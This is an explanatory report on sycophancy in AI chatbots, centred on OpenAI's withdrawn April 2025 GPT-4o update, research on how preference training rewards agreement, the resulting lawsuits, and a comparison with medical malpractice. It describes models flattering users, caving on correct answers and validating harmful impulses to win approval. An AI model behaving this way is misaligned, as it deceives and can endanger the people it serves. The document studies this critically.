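# Developer accountability for sycophantic and user-pleasing AI behavior since 2025

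## Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In artificial intelligence, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It is most visible in chatbots, which may praise a weak business plan or, when a user objects to a correct answer, apologize and give a wrong one. Researchers had written about the problem for years before it came to the general public's attention in the last week of April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later because it praised users too lavishly.

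The withdrawal began a longer argument about who is accountable for such behavior. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that dozens of private plaintiffs now allege that ChatGPT contributed to suicides, mental health crises or acts of violence. At least ten US states have sued OpenAI, and legislatures have begun to write rules for chatbot design. It is still disputed whether any of this restrains developers, meaning the companies that train a model or offer the chatbot built on it. Medicine offers one comparison, since clinicians also advise people who may prefer reassurance and have long been accountable to courts and licensing boards for that advice. The April 2025 update is one of the best-documented AI cases. OpenAI published two accounts of its mistake within a week, and reporters later interviewed dozens of its current and former staff.

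### What counts as sycophancy

It is often right to agree with users, such as when they believe that whales are mammals, or to sympathize with them, such as when a parent has just died. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions that must all hold for a reply to be sycophantic. First, the user has given a cue, such as a belief, a preference, a leading question or a flattering self-description. Second, the model's reply shifts toward that cue. Third, the shift damages what the paper calls epistemic integrity, because the reply omits a needed correction, overstates certainty, accepts a premise unexamined or leaves out alternatives that the user ought to know about.

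Suppose a woman writes that her manager humiliated her in a meeting and must be plotting to get rid of her. A reply that acknowledges how painful the meeting sounds meets at most the conditions about the cue and the shift. A reply that confirms the plot on her suspicion alone meets all three. Li and colleagues have tried the test on only 48 items, so it remains a proposal, but it distinguishes sycophancy from warmth, politeness and empathy, which are often confused with it. It also corrects the common assumption that a sycophantic reply must contain a false statement, because a chatbot can also mislead by praising a plan without grounds or by helping with one whose premise it should have questioned.

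Models also commonly make errors that are not sycophantic, since they may not know the right answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore counts only questions that the model answers correctly when the prompt is neutral. If the model changes its answer after the user suggests a different one, ignorance cannot explain the change. The paper treats sycophantic agreement (echoing a user's claim that contradicts the model's own answer) and sycophantic praise as separate behaviors.

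Researchers still disagree about what counts as sycophancy. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes a growing split between "substantive" sycophancy, where the model's judgment moves toward the user's, and "social" sycophancy, which covers excessive praise, validation and tacit acceptance of the user's framing. Social sycophancy can occur without any change of judgment, and whether it is objectionable depends on the context. This makes it harder to hold developers accountable, because excessive encouragement is harder to demonstrate than a reversed answer to a sum. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, or endorsing what users assert, want or think of themselves when the model should correct them, add a caveat or hold its ground. The study's automated grader matched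 the majority verdict of three human labelers on 275 of 299 examples. The labelers were three of the paper's authors, who discussed conflicting cases before finalizing their labels, so the result shows that people can apply the distinction, but perhaps not that independent labelers would apply it the same way.

Engagement-driven design differs from sycophancy in that it consists of design choices meant to make people use a product longer or more often, such as reminders or a closing question that invites another message. A product can have all of these features without flattering anyone, and a model can flatter users merely because the people who rated its answers liked being agreed with. The two overlap when flattery brings users back and the developer picks the version that brings back the most. Complaints against chatbot companies tend to allege both. Transcripts can show that a model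 was sycophantic, but a claim about engagement-driven design depends on internal metrics, memos and the reasons for a decision.

### How training on approval produces agreement

Preference training means training a model toward answers that people, or a model of people's judgments, rate highly. It comes late in the making of a chatbot. The developer first trains a network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing (pre-training), then trains it on sample prompts paired with good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Preference training follows, roughly in these steps:

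1. The developer collects judgments. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a single answer.
2. From those judgments the developer fits a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people will like. Its output serves as a reward signal, a score that tells the model during training which answers to favor.
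3. The model writes answers to a prompt, and the reward signal scores each one.
4. The training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring answers less likely, and the cycle repeats over a great many prompts.

The cycle includes no check on whether people chose an answer because it was true or because it was pleasant. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the OpenAI episode cites a 2023 study by Anthropic, a rival developer, which found that models of human preference often score a well-written sycophantic answer higher than an accurate one that contradicts the user.

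Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out exactly when the cycle makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known form of preference training.) In the usual setup the reward model predicts people's choices from the difference between two scores:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

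Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of one point gives A about a 73 percent chance. If people pick the agreeable answer more often than the facts warrant, the fitting procedure can reproduce their choices only by giving agreeable answers higher scores. Training then reweights everything the model might write:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

β stands for how hard the training pushes toward high scores. Agreement with a user's mistake therefore becomes more common on a given prompt if, and only if, the average of e^(β × score) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the correcting ones. The shift is largest where the model was previously split between agreeing and correcting, and small where it already corrected the mistake almost every time. Because the exponential magnifies high scores, a few very highly rated flattering answers can make agreement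 more common under strong training pressure, even if correcting answers score higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues then tested how often publicly available reward models favor agreement with a user's mistake. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated and scored 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. The researchers also had a model draw several replies to each prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Drawing more replies made the selected answer more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favored agreement, and more truthful on the others. Preference training therefore amplifies whatever lean the judgments contain on each prompt, rather than increasing flattery in general.

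Raters may favor agreement because they like an answer that feels supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief, or because they share the belief and mistake the wrong answer for the right one. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that if the second reason is common, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also grades the reply. ChatGPT users grade replies to their own prompts when they click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer.

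Developers usually combine several reward signals in training, and the weight given to each signal matters as much as the scores it produces. For example, a user might ask whether to put all her savings into a friend's restaurant. One candidate answer lays out the risks, and another congratulates her on her courage. The main reward, built to reflect accuracy and helpfulness, might score the candid answer higher, while a second reward, built from users' ratings, might score the flattering one higher.

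| | Main reward | User-rating reward | Total with ratings at 10% | Total with ratings at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Flattering answer | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

When users' ratings have a weight of 10 percent, the candid answer gets the higher combined reward. Above 25 percent, the flattering answer does. Neither answer has changed, and the candid one still scores higher on the main reward, so someone inspecting that reward alone would find nothing wrong with it. If the model was equally likely to give either answer at the start and β is 10, the reweighting formula gives the flattering answer a probability of about 23 percent at a weight of 10 percent and 77 percent at a weight of 40 percent. If β is 30, the probability at the 40 percent weight rises to 97 percent.

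### How much of the fault lies in preferences

Three studies from late 2026 complicate the idea that sycophancy comes from users' taste for praise. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three open models whose makers publish a copy of the model after each training stage. They measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer under pushback, echoed the user's opinions and over-validated people asking for advice. After supervised fine-tuning, but before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Fine-tuning also used 7 to 43 times as many training examples as preference training, including the datasets that most strongly activated the models' internal pattern for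 sycophancy.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, studied 13 versions of open models from five families and found that two sycophantic behaviors arose at different stages of training. Pre-training alone was enough to make a model lean toward a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". When a user questioned a correct answer without giving a reason, pre-trained models mostly kept the answer, but every version with further training dropped it more often than the pre-trained model it came from. Preference training did not always increase this second behavior. In one family it reduced the caving, which was highest after fine-tuning, while in another the caving increased at every stage.

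Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human comparisons between answers. The preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival only modestly more often than it was less agreeable. The margins were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and were often largest where agreement was appropriate. The collections also differed in how people responded when a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. Voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favored the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while annotators in a project that sampled people across five countries slightly favored the less validating one. How a developer gathers opinions, and from whom, therefore affects what its model learns.

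These findings are limited because the models that Yang and colleagues traced are small, with three to eight billion parameters, and much of their fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training and may have passed on a tendency to agree. Outsiders cannot run the same test on GPT-4o. The results also do not contradict OpenAI's explanation of April 2025, which concerns a sudden difference between two versions of one product. A model may acquire most of its ordinary sycophancy in early training and still become much more sycophantic after a change to its rewards. The studies do weaken the defense that models flatter users because users ask for it. Yang and colleagues observe that the usual explanation attributes sycophancy to users' preferences, even though the developer chooses the training data and benefits from the extra use. The developer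 also chooses how heavily to weight each reward.

### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI had a written standard against sycophancy before the update. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, had included an instruction since February 2025 to act like "a firm sounding board" rather than dole out praise, the technology site The Decoder reported at the time.

The fullest account of what followed is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2. Since launching GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, the company had shipped five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each one, teams tested many small changes separately and merged the promising ones. The April candidate combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based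 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This resembles the invented example above, except that OpenAI did not publish its weights. The company added that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later measured a similar effect in other systems. Placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models.

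The candidate model then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects from mathematics to chat performance and personality, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which the company gives a small share of users the new version and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users, which does not include flattery of well-meaning ones. Some of the expert testers who tried the model before release said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

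OpenAI had to choose between favorable test results and its human testers' unease, and it went with the test results. It later called this the wrong decision. In hindsight, the evidence was flawed because the new reward and the A/B test both relied partly on users' approval, so a version that had learned to win approval improperly was bound to do well. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the human testers.

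The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. Over the weekend, users began posting examples of inappropriate praise from the model. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, as a stopgap, it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that recent updates had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" (Engadget, *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*, 2025).

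OpenAI explained itself first in a short post that Tuesday, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which had pushed the model toward answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous", and noted that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The post of May 2 was blunter about the possible consequences. The model had also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, all of which OpenAI said could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. (Experiments have since tested whether agreeable answers do harm people.)

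In the April post, OpenAI presents thumbs ratings as a routine part of teaching models how to behave, while in the May post it describes a reward signal based on them as new in the update. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, but it did not say so. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings to shape the model like this before, despite collecting them for years.

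OpenAI promised several changes to its release rules:

- Reviewers would treat behavior problems, including personality, reliability and deception, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good.
- Sycophancy tests would join the launch process, and hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
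- Some updates would first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

In its April post, OpenAI had also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training and to let users choose among several personalities. All of these commitments were voluntary, and the company named no outside body to check on them. Skeptics doubted at the time that better procedures would be enough. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported for Fortune that experts saw no easy fix for AI that is too eager to please.

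### Why OpenAI shipped it

OpenAI wrote little about commercial motives in its posts. The New York Times covered them in November 2025, after interviewing more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the company had begun tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023, which was controversial among staff who cared more about research. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for the product team.

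Engineers had built many versions of the update, and OpenAI A/B tested the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the answers of the standout version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. OpenAI put performance metrics ahead of these objections and released HH. When staff later analyzed the update, they concluded that training had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o updates on millions of choices that users made between slightly different answers to their own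 questions.

OpenAI wrote in its May post that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that before the release, the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. The company may have meant only that no formal test report used the word. The discrepancy matters because courts treat a company that overlooked a danger differently from one that heard a warning and went ahead. Some of the Times's sources spoke anonymously, and probably only internal records can settle what the people who approved the launch had read.

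According to the reporting, OpenAI picked a version that users liked and returned to, over the objection of the team responsible for tone. Nobody quoted in the investigation says that the company set out to build a sycophantic model. A high return rate is also ambiguous, since people return to useful tools as well as flattering ones, and an OpenAI spokesperson defended the measure on those grounds. The lack of a test for sycophancy is harder to excuse, because OpenAI's own rules already discouraged it and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

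No court or regulator forced the withdrawal. Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions a legal demand, and the timing makes one unlikely. The first wrongful-death suit against the company over ChatGPT came in August 2025, from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager. No US state sued until June 2026, when Florida filed what its attorney general called a first-in-the-nation case (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Some executives may have feared future litigation that weekend, but the visible cause was ridicule. For example, one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

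Ridicule worked quickly, but only up to a point. The version that OpenAI restored was a March release known internally as GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was one of the updates Altman had just called too sycophantic, and that the company kept it so as not to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI told the public that users were back on a version with more balanced behavior. That was true by comparison with HH, but GG remained the default for a vast number of people until the summer. (OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users after first removing it in August 2025, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.)

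### The routes to accountability

A developer's exposure is the legal, regulatory and reputational consequences it risks through its product's behavior. In the United States, these consequences arise in four main ways, each with its own terminology.

A person who says a chatbot injured them, or the family of someone who died, can sue for damages. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff argues that the developer caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. For professions and trades, the standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a reasonable member of the field. A negligence claim over the April 2025 update would depend on whether a reasonable developer would have tested for sycophancy before release, and Anthropic's earlier evaluation would help a plaintiff argue that it would have.

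Under strict product liability, a developer is liable for harm from a defective product however much care it took. Defects include flaws in the design that make the product unreasonably dangerous (design defects) and inadequate warning of a danger the developer knew or should have known about (failure to warn). Plaintiffs usually plead several theories together. One complaint over GPT-4o that Tech Observer describes combines strict liability and negligence, each for both design and warnings, with claims of unfair competition and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

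Developers may try to invoke Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. That protection applies more easily to a forum that hosts its users' posts than to a chatbot, whose developer built the model that writes the answers. On February 3, 2026, similar suits against OpenAI were combined into one coordinated proceeding in San Francisco Superior Court, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, a legal advocacy group. Coordination puts related cases before one judge but does not decide whether any of the claims are true.

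**State enforcement.** A state attorney general can sue under consumer protection law for deceptive or unfair business practices, usually without proving that a particular customer was injured. States have also accused OpenAI of public nuisance, which is unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety. They can seek civil penalties, which are fines paid to the state, and an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it.

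The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names both OpenAI and Altman personally. Its core claim, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, is that OpenAI systematically overrode safety concerns to gain market share and capital. Eight more states sued on October 14, 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's agreeable and engaging design leads users to trust it and can reinforce dangerous beliefs. California sued in November, accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). As of December 2026, the states' claims remain allegations.

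Attorneys general can also demand documents before they sue. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 of them served OpenAI with a subpoena. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) says the subpoena covers records on both sycophancy and user retention. Such records could show whether the company saw the two as connected.

A legislature can set specific duties for chatbots in advance, such as what a company must disclose or how its product must respond to a user in crisis. Breaking the law is then a wrong in itself, so nobody has to argue about what a reasonable developer would have done. A rule requiring a notice or a safety procedure is easier to draft than a ban on undue flattery, which would need a definition that researchers have not yet agreed on.

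**Reputation.** Bad publicity can drive away a developer's customers, staff and investors even if no one proves a legal claim. As far as the public record shows, this was the only one of the four routes at work in April 2025, and it led OpenAI to withdraw the update within days. But it works only if people notice the fault and mind it. The users who complained that weekend could tell that the praise was absurd, but users who believe such praise have no reason to complain and may well give it a thumbs-up.

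## How liability and licensing acted on clinicians

Patients may be pleased to get the scan or pills they asked for, whether or not the treatment or test helps them. American doctors and hospitals have had a financial reason to please patients, because patient surveys can affect what they earn. Courts, licensing boards and, in the worst cases, prosecutors have given them reasons to refuse such requests.

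Researchers dispute whether the threat of being sued or losing a license kept doctors careful, which matters when asking whether similar threats would work on chatbot developers. Most studies find that care is no better where doctors face more liability, although a few find some improvement. There is considerably stronger evidence that doctors change their behavior for fear of lawsuits.

### How satisfaction scores came to affect pay

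*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) reports that health plans used patient surveys to evaluate physicians and set their incentive pay. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the federal insurance program for older Americans, required participating plans to publish their satisfaction data. It also began offering hospitals money for higher scores on HCAHPS, a national survey of discharged patients, according to *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*.

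Suppose a man with a few days of low back pain asks for an advanced scan. The scan will probably not help him, and it may turn up a harmless abnormality that leads to further tests or treatment. If the doctor orders it, he goes home content and fills in the satisfaction survey long before any harm occurs. Fenton and colleagues cite earlier research that physicians often agree to such requests and that their patients are then more satisfied. Physicians whose pay depended more on satisfaction were also more likely to provide such discretionary services.

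Doctors can refuse a request and still satisfy the patient if they take the patient's worry seriously and explain their reasons. But this takes longer, so a busy doctor has a second reason to order the scan.

Fenton and colleagues tested whether satisfied patients fare better. They used data on 51,946 adults who had recently seen a doctor, drawn from a national survey that followed the same people over two years. In the first year, participants reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their care from 0 to 10. The researchers compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied, adjusting for factors including income, insurance, health and earlier use of care.

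In the second year, the most satisfied patients had 12 percent higher odds of a hospital admission but slightly lower odds of an emergency visit. Their care cost 8.8 percent more, and their prescription drugs 9.1 percent more. Death records, available for 36,428 participants, showed 1,396 deaths over an average of 3.9 years. The risk of death was 26 percent higher among the most satisfied, with a confidence interval of 5 to 53 percent.

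Sick people may rely more on their doctors and therefore like them better, which could explain the result even if the care did no harm. But when Fenton and colleagues left out patients with poor health and several chronic diseases, the difference in mortality grew to 44 percent. Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012), in *Satisfied to Death*, replied with several methodological reasons why the association might be spurious. Other research points the opposite way. One study cited in the *Primer* found that Medicare spent $2,698 less per major operation at hospitals with higher satisfaction scores, and *Elements of patient satisfaction* cites another in which satisfied hospital patients had a lower risk of readmission.

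The survey questions also weaken Fenton's study as evidence against pleasing patients. Four of the five concern listening, explanation, respect and time, which are parts of good care. None of the five covers whether the doctor gave the patient what she wanted, and the researchers did not measure how much unnecessary care anyone received. The study is therefore weak evidence that pleasing patients kills them, but better evidence for the narrower point that a high satisfaction score does not guarantee a good medical result.

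### The pain questions

The best-known dispute over satisfaction scores concerned opioids. The HCAHPS survey asked patients how well hospital staff had controlled their pain, and the answers affected the hospital's Medicare payment. Doctors worried that this rewarded liberal prescribing. Medical Economics' *AMA wins pain management rule change* recounts how the American Medical Association took the complaint to CMS.

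The evidence for the worry came largely from clinicians' accounts of their own work. When CMS proposed in 2016 to stop counting the pain questions, the federal health department acknowledged that many clinicians felt pressure to overprescribe. It added that the questions had "a very limited connection" to Medicare payments, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS proposes eliminating pain management from HCAHPS payment score*. When it announced the final rule that November, CMS (2016) wrote that there was "no empirical evidence" that the questions unduly influenced prescribing.

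Neither statement rules out an effect. A hospital manager may care about a published score even if little money depends on it, and may pass that concern on to staff. Fenton's finding on drug spending is consistent with the worry, but it covers all prescription drugs, so it cannot show that clinicians prescribed opioids to improve survey scores.

CMS nevertheless removed the pain questions from the payment formula, starting in fiscal year 2018. It also rewrote them to ask how staff had communicated about pain instead of how well they had controlled it. Later it concluded that even the new questions might lead staff to prescribe more opioids to raise their scores. CMS dropped them from the survey for patients discharged from October 2019 onward, citing a presidential commission on the opioid crisis and a federal law on addiction treatment, the SUPPORT Act.

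Opioid prescribing in the United States had already been falling for several years, so the change is not a clean test of the original worry. But it is a clear case of a regulator changing a reward because it suspected harm, without first proving that harm or punishing the doctors who had responded to the reward.

### What a doctor risked by giving in

Suppose a woman with chronic back pain asks her doctor to double her opioid dose. He agrees without checking what else she takes. The new dose, combined with her sleeping pills, makes her so drowsy that she falls and breaks a hip.

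She can bring a malpractice claim, which is a negligence claim against a professional. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, list the four things she must prove:

1. The doctor had a duty to care for her, which he took on by accepting her as a patient.
2. He breached that duty by falling short of professional standards. Expert witnesses would typically testify about what a competent doctor does before raising an opioid dose, such as checking the patient's other prescriptions.
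3. The breach caused her injury. If she would have fallen anyway, her claim fails.
4. The injury led to losses that a court can compensate, such as hospital bills and pain.

Whether the patient liked the doctor does not affect his liability. Her request for the drug does not excuse him either, although in many states a court can reduce the award if she was partly at fault. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that 31 percent of US physicians have been sued for malpractice at some point in their careers, and that more than 70 percent of the suits end without a payment.

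If she wins or settles, the doctor's insurer usually pays. Insurers could restrain careless doctors by charging them more, as car insurers do with bad drivers. But Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) explain in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* that a paid claim does not ordinarily raise a physician's premium, because one physician's risk is hard to price from a handful of claims. Hospitals bear the cost more directly, because their premiums tend to follow their own claims records and some insure themselves. They therefore have more reason to install software that flags the dangerous combination.

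The patient can also complain to the state medical board, which licenses doctors and can discipline them without proof that she suffered a compensable loss. The board may reprimand the doctor, order training or supervision, or suspend or revoke his license. A federal data bank records disciplinary actions and malpractice payments, and hospitals must check it before they let a doctor treat patients there. Insurance may cover the doctor's legal costs before the board, but it cannot restore his license.

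Criminal prosecution is generally reserved for much worse conduct. Federal law allows doctors to prescribe controlled drugs only for a legitimate medical purpose and in the usual course of practice. In Ruan v. United States (2022), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that a doctor knew or intended that a prescription was unauthorized, so carelessness is not enough for a federal drug conviction. States can prosecute doctors for homicide if they consciously disregard a danger to life. In 2015, for example, a Los Angeles jury convicted the physician Hsiu-Ying Tseng of second-degree murder over the deaths of three patients to whom she had prescribed drugs. The doctor in the invented case would be unlikely to be prosecuted for one careless prescription.

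### Whether malpractice liability made care safer

Researchers have studied malpractice liability extensively. Mello and colleagues searched five databases and found 37 US studies, published between 1990 and November 2019, that related doctors' liability risk to the quality of care. The studies measured liability through insurance premiums, the frequency and size of payments, or state laws that limit lawsuits. The review looked for signs of deterrence, meaning better results where liability was higher.

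| What the studies measured | Studies | No sign of deterrence | Some sign of deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care in pregnancy and childbirth | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside childbirth | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Complications, screening, patient satisfaction and other measures | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Some studies measured several outcomes and appear in more than one row. The last column makes liability look more effective than the evidence suggests, because many of the studies in it ran many statistical tests and found deterrence in only a few. One study of births ran 56 tests and found significant signs of deterrence in two. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about three significant results, in either direction. Another study estimated that doubling a county's malpractice awards per person lowered its overall death rate by 2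 percent. Mello and colleagues considered that effect surprisingly large, since medical injuries cause only a small fraction of deaths.

The review does not show that liability is useless. All but one of its studies compared places or periods with more and less liability, so they cannot show what would happen with none. A town that raises its speeding fine from $200 to $250 and sees no change in driving still knows little about the effect of abolishing the fine. An accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), argues that the reviewers may have biased their result toward finding no effect by pooling subtle legal reforms with other measures of risk. Doctors often do not understand the law well enough to notice a small change in it.

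Most of the studies that Mello and colleagues reviewed covered hospitals, so they provide little evidence about office visits in which patients ask for scans and pills. The reviewers also left out most studies of diagnostic tests and cesarean sections, because doctors tend to overuse both and a higher number does not clearly mean better care. Their review therefore cannot show whether liability makes doctors refuse unnecessary requests.

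The one study with a true absence of liability comes from the US military. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used a rule that bars active-duty patients from suing over care at military facilities. Their dependents can sue over the same care, and all patients can sue if a civilian facility treats them. The researchers drew on records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. In simplified form, they compared:

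effect of immunity = (active-duty on base − active-duty off base) − (others on base − others off base)

The first difference includes the effect of immunity and any other differences between military and civilian hospitals. The second includes only those other differences, so subtracting it should leave the effect of immunity. The researchers also tested this using closures of base hospitals, which sent many active-duty patients to civilian facilities where they could sue.

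Both methods produced similar estimates. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that immunity reduced inpatient spending by about 5 percent and that diagnostic testing was 22 percent lower among patients who could not sue. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients, although they call their evidence suggestive. Active-duty patients are unusually healthy, and military doctors, who are more likely to earn a salary, may have less to gain from extra tests. These doctors also keep their licenses and answer to superiors, so the study shows the effect of removing lawsuits while other forms of accountability remained.

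The best evidence for deterrence comes from Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after the caps. An earlier version compared the five states with 26 others that adopted no caps in the period and estimated the increase at 10 to 15 percent across a broad range of injuries. Deaths did not clearly rise. In *Big Data and Deterrence*, a review of the earlier version for the legal site Jotwell, Engstrom (2015) notes that quality declined gradually, so studies that covered only the first years after a reform may have missed the decline.

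Mello and colleagues considered Zabinski and Black's results an outlier but found no obvious flaw in the study beyond its narrow focus on one kind of reform. Outside childbirth, 62 of its 93 tests for nonfatal injuries showed deterrence, far too many to attribute to chance. But only five states changed their laws, so something else that happened there could have caused the rise, as Zabinski and Black acknowledge.

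The legal standard of care may matter more than limits on damages. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality?*, studied states that changed the standard courts use to judge doctors. Treatment seemed to improve where the law began to require better care, and Courtemanche and Garuccio add that the gains came in areas where care had been poor. Frakes and Jena found no decline in quality after damage caps, which conflicts with Zabinski and Black's findings.

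The most recent review is Courtemanche and Garuccio's own, from January 2026, which covers more than 100 pieces of evidence. They conclude that caps on damages for pain and suffering generally reduce the use of health care without making patients worse off. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in lower liability, funded the work, though Courtemanche and Garuccio present the views as their own. They also concede that a finding of no effect can mean either that nothing changed or that the study was too imprecise to detect a change.

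An ordinary increase in malpractice liability probably does little for the average hospital patient. A sharp cut may allow some additional nonfatal injuries, and a clearer or more demanding standard may prevent some.

### Why the threat was weak

Few of the injuries that malpractice law is meant to prevent lead to a lawsuit. Engstrom estimates that about 2 percent of negligently injured patients sue, and one in six valid claims wins no compensation. Doctors also face many claims with little or no merit, so they come to see lawsuits as bad luck and learn little from them. They complain that they cannot tell in advance what the law requires in a particular case. Some medical errors are also momentary slips that resolving to be careful cannot prevent. Giving in to a patient's request is deliberate, so it should be easier to deter, but the studies in Mello's review do not test this separately.

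Claims do identify a small group of doctors with repeated problems. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert, Bismark and colleagues, 2016) examined 66,426 claims paid on behalf of 54,099 US physicians from 2005 through 2014. About 1 percent of all physicians accounted for nearly a third of the claims.

Studdert and other colleagues then followed 480,894 physicians from 2008 through 2015 to see what happened to such doctors. Almost 93 percent of those with five or more paid claims continued to practice, though their odds of leaving medicine were 45 percent higher than those of physicians with none. Their odds of moving into solo practice, where they have fewer colleagues to notice mistakes, were more than twice as high. The study could not show whether those who left had lost a license, lost their insurance or chosen to stop. Studdert urged regulators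 and liability insurers to watch repeated claims more closely, according to Medical Xpress' *What happens to claim-prone physicians?* (2019).

The average payment in that study was $355,631, but few negligently injured patients sue, which weakens the deterrent. If only 2 percent sue and five in six of those receive the average payment, the expected payment per negligent injury is about $6,000. This estimate is crude because it combines figures from different sources, and it overstates the doctor's own expected loss because the insurer pays nearly all of it.

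Being accused of malpractice may affect doctors more than the money at stake. Carroll, Cutler and Jena (2021), in *How do Physicians Respond to Malpractice Allegations?*, used complete records of patient care and malpractice complaints for emergency physicians in Florida. After an allegation, doctors handled 9 percent fewer discharges, and their treatment of each patient cost 5 percent more. They reacted in much the same way whether the claim led to a payment or the accuser dropped it, and they changed how they treated all kinds of patients, including those with conditions unrelated to the complaint. This suggests that an accusation makes doctors more cautious in general, without necessarily teaching them what they did wrong.

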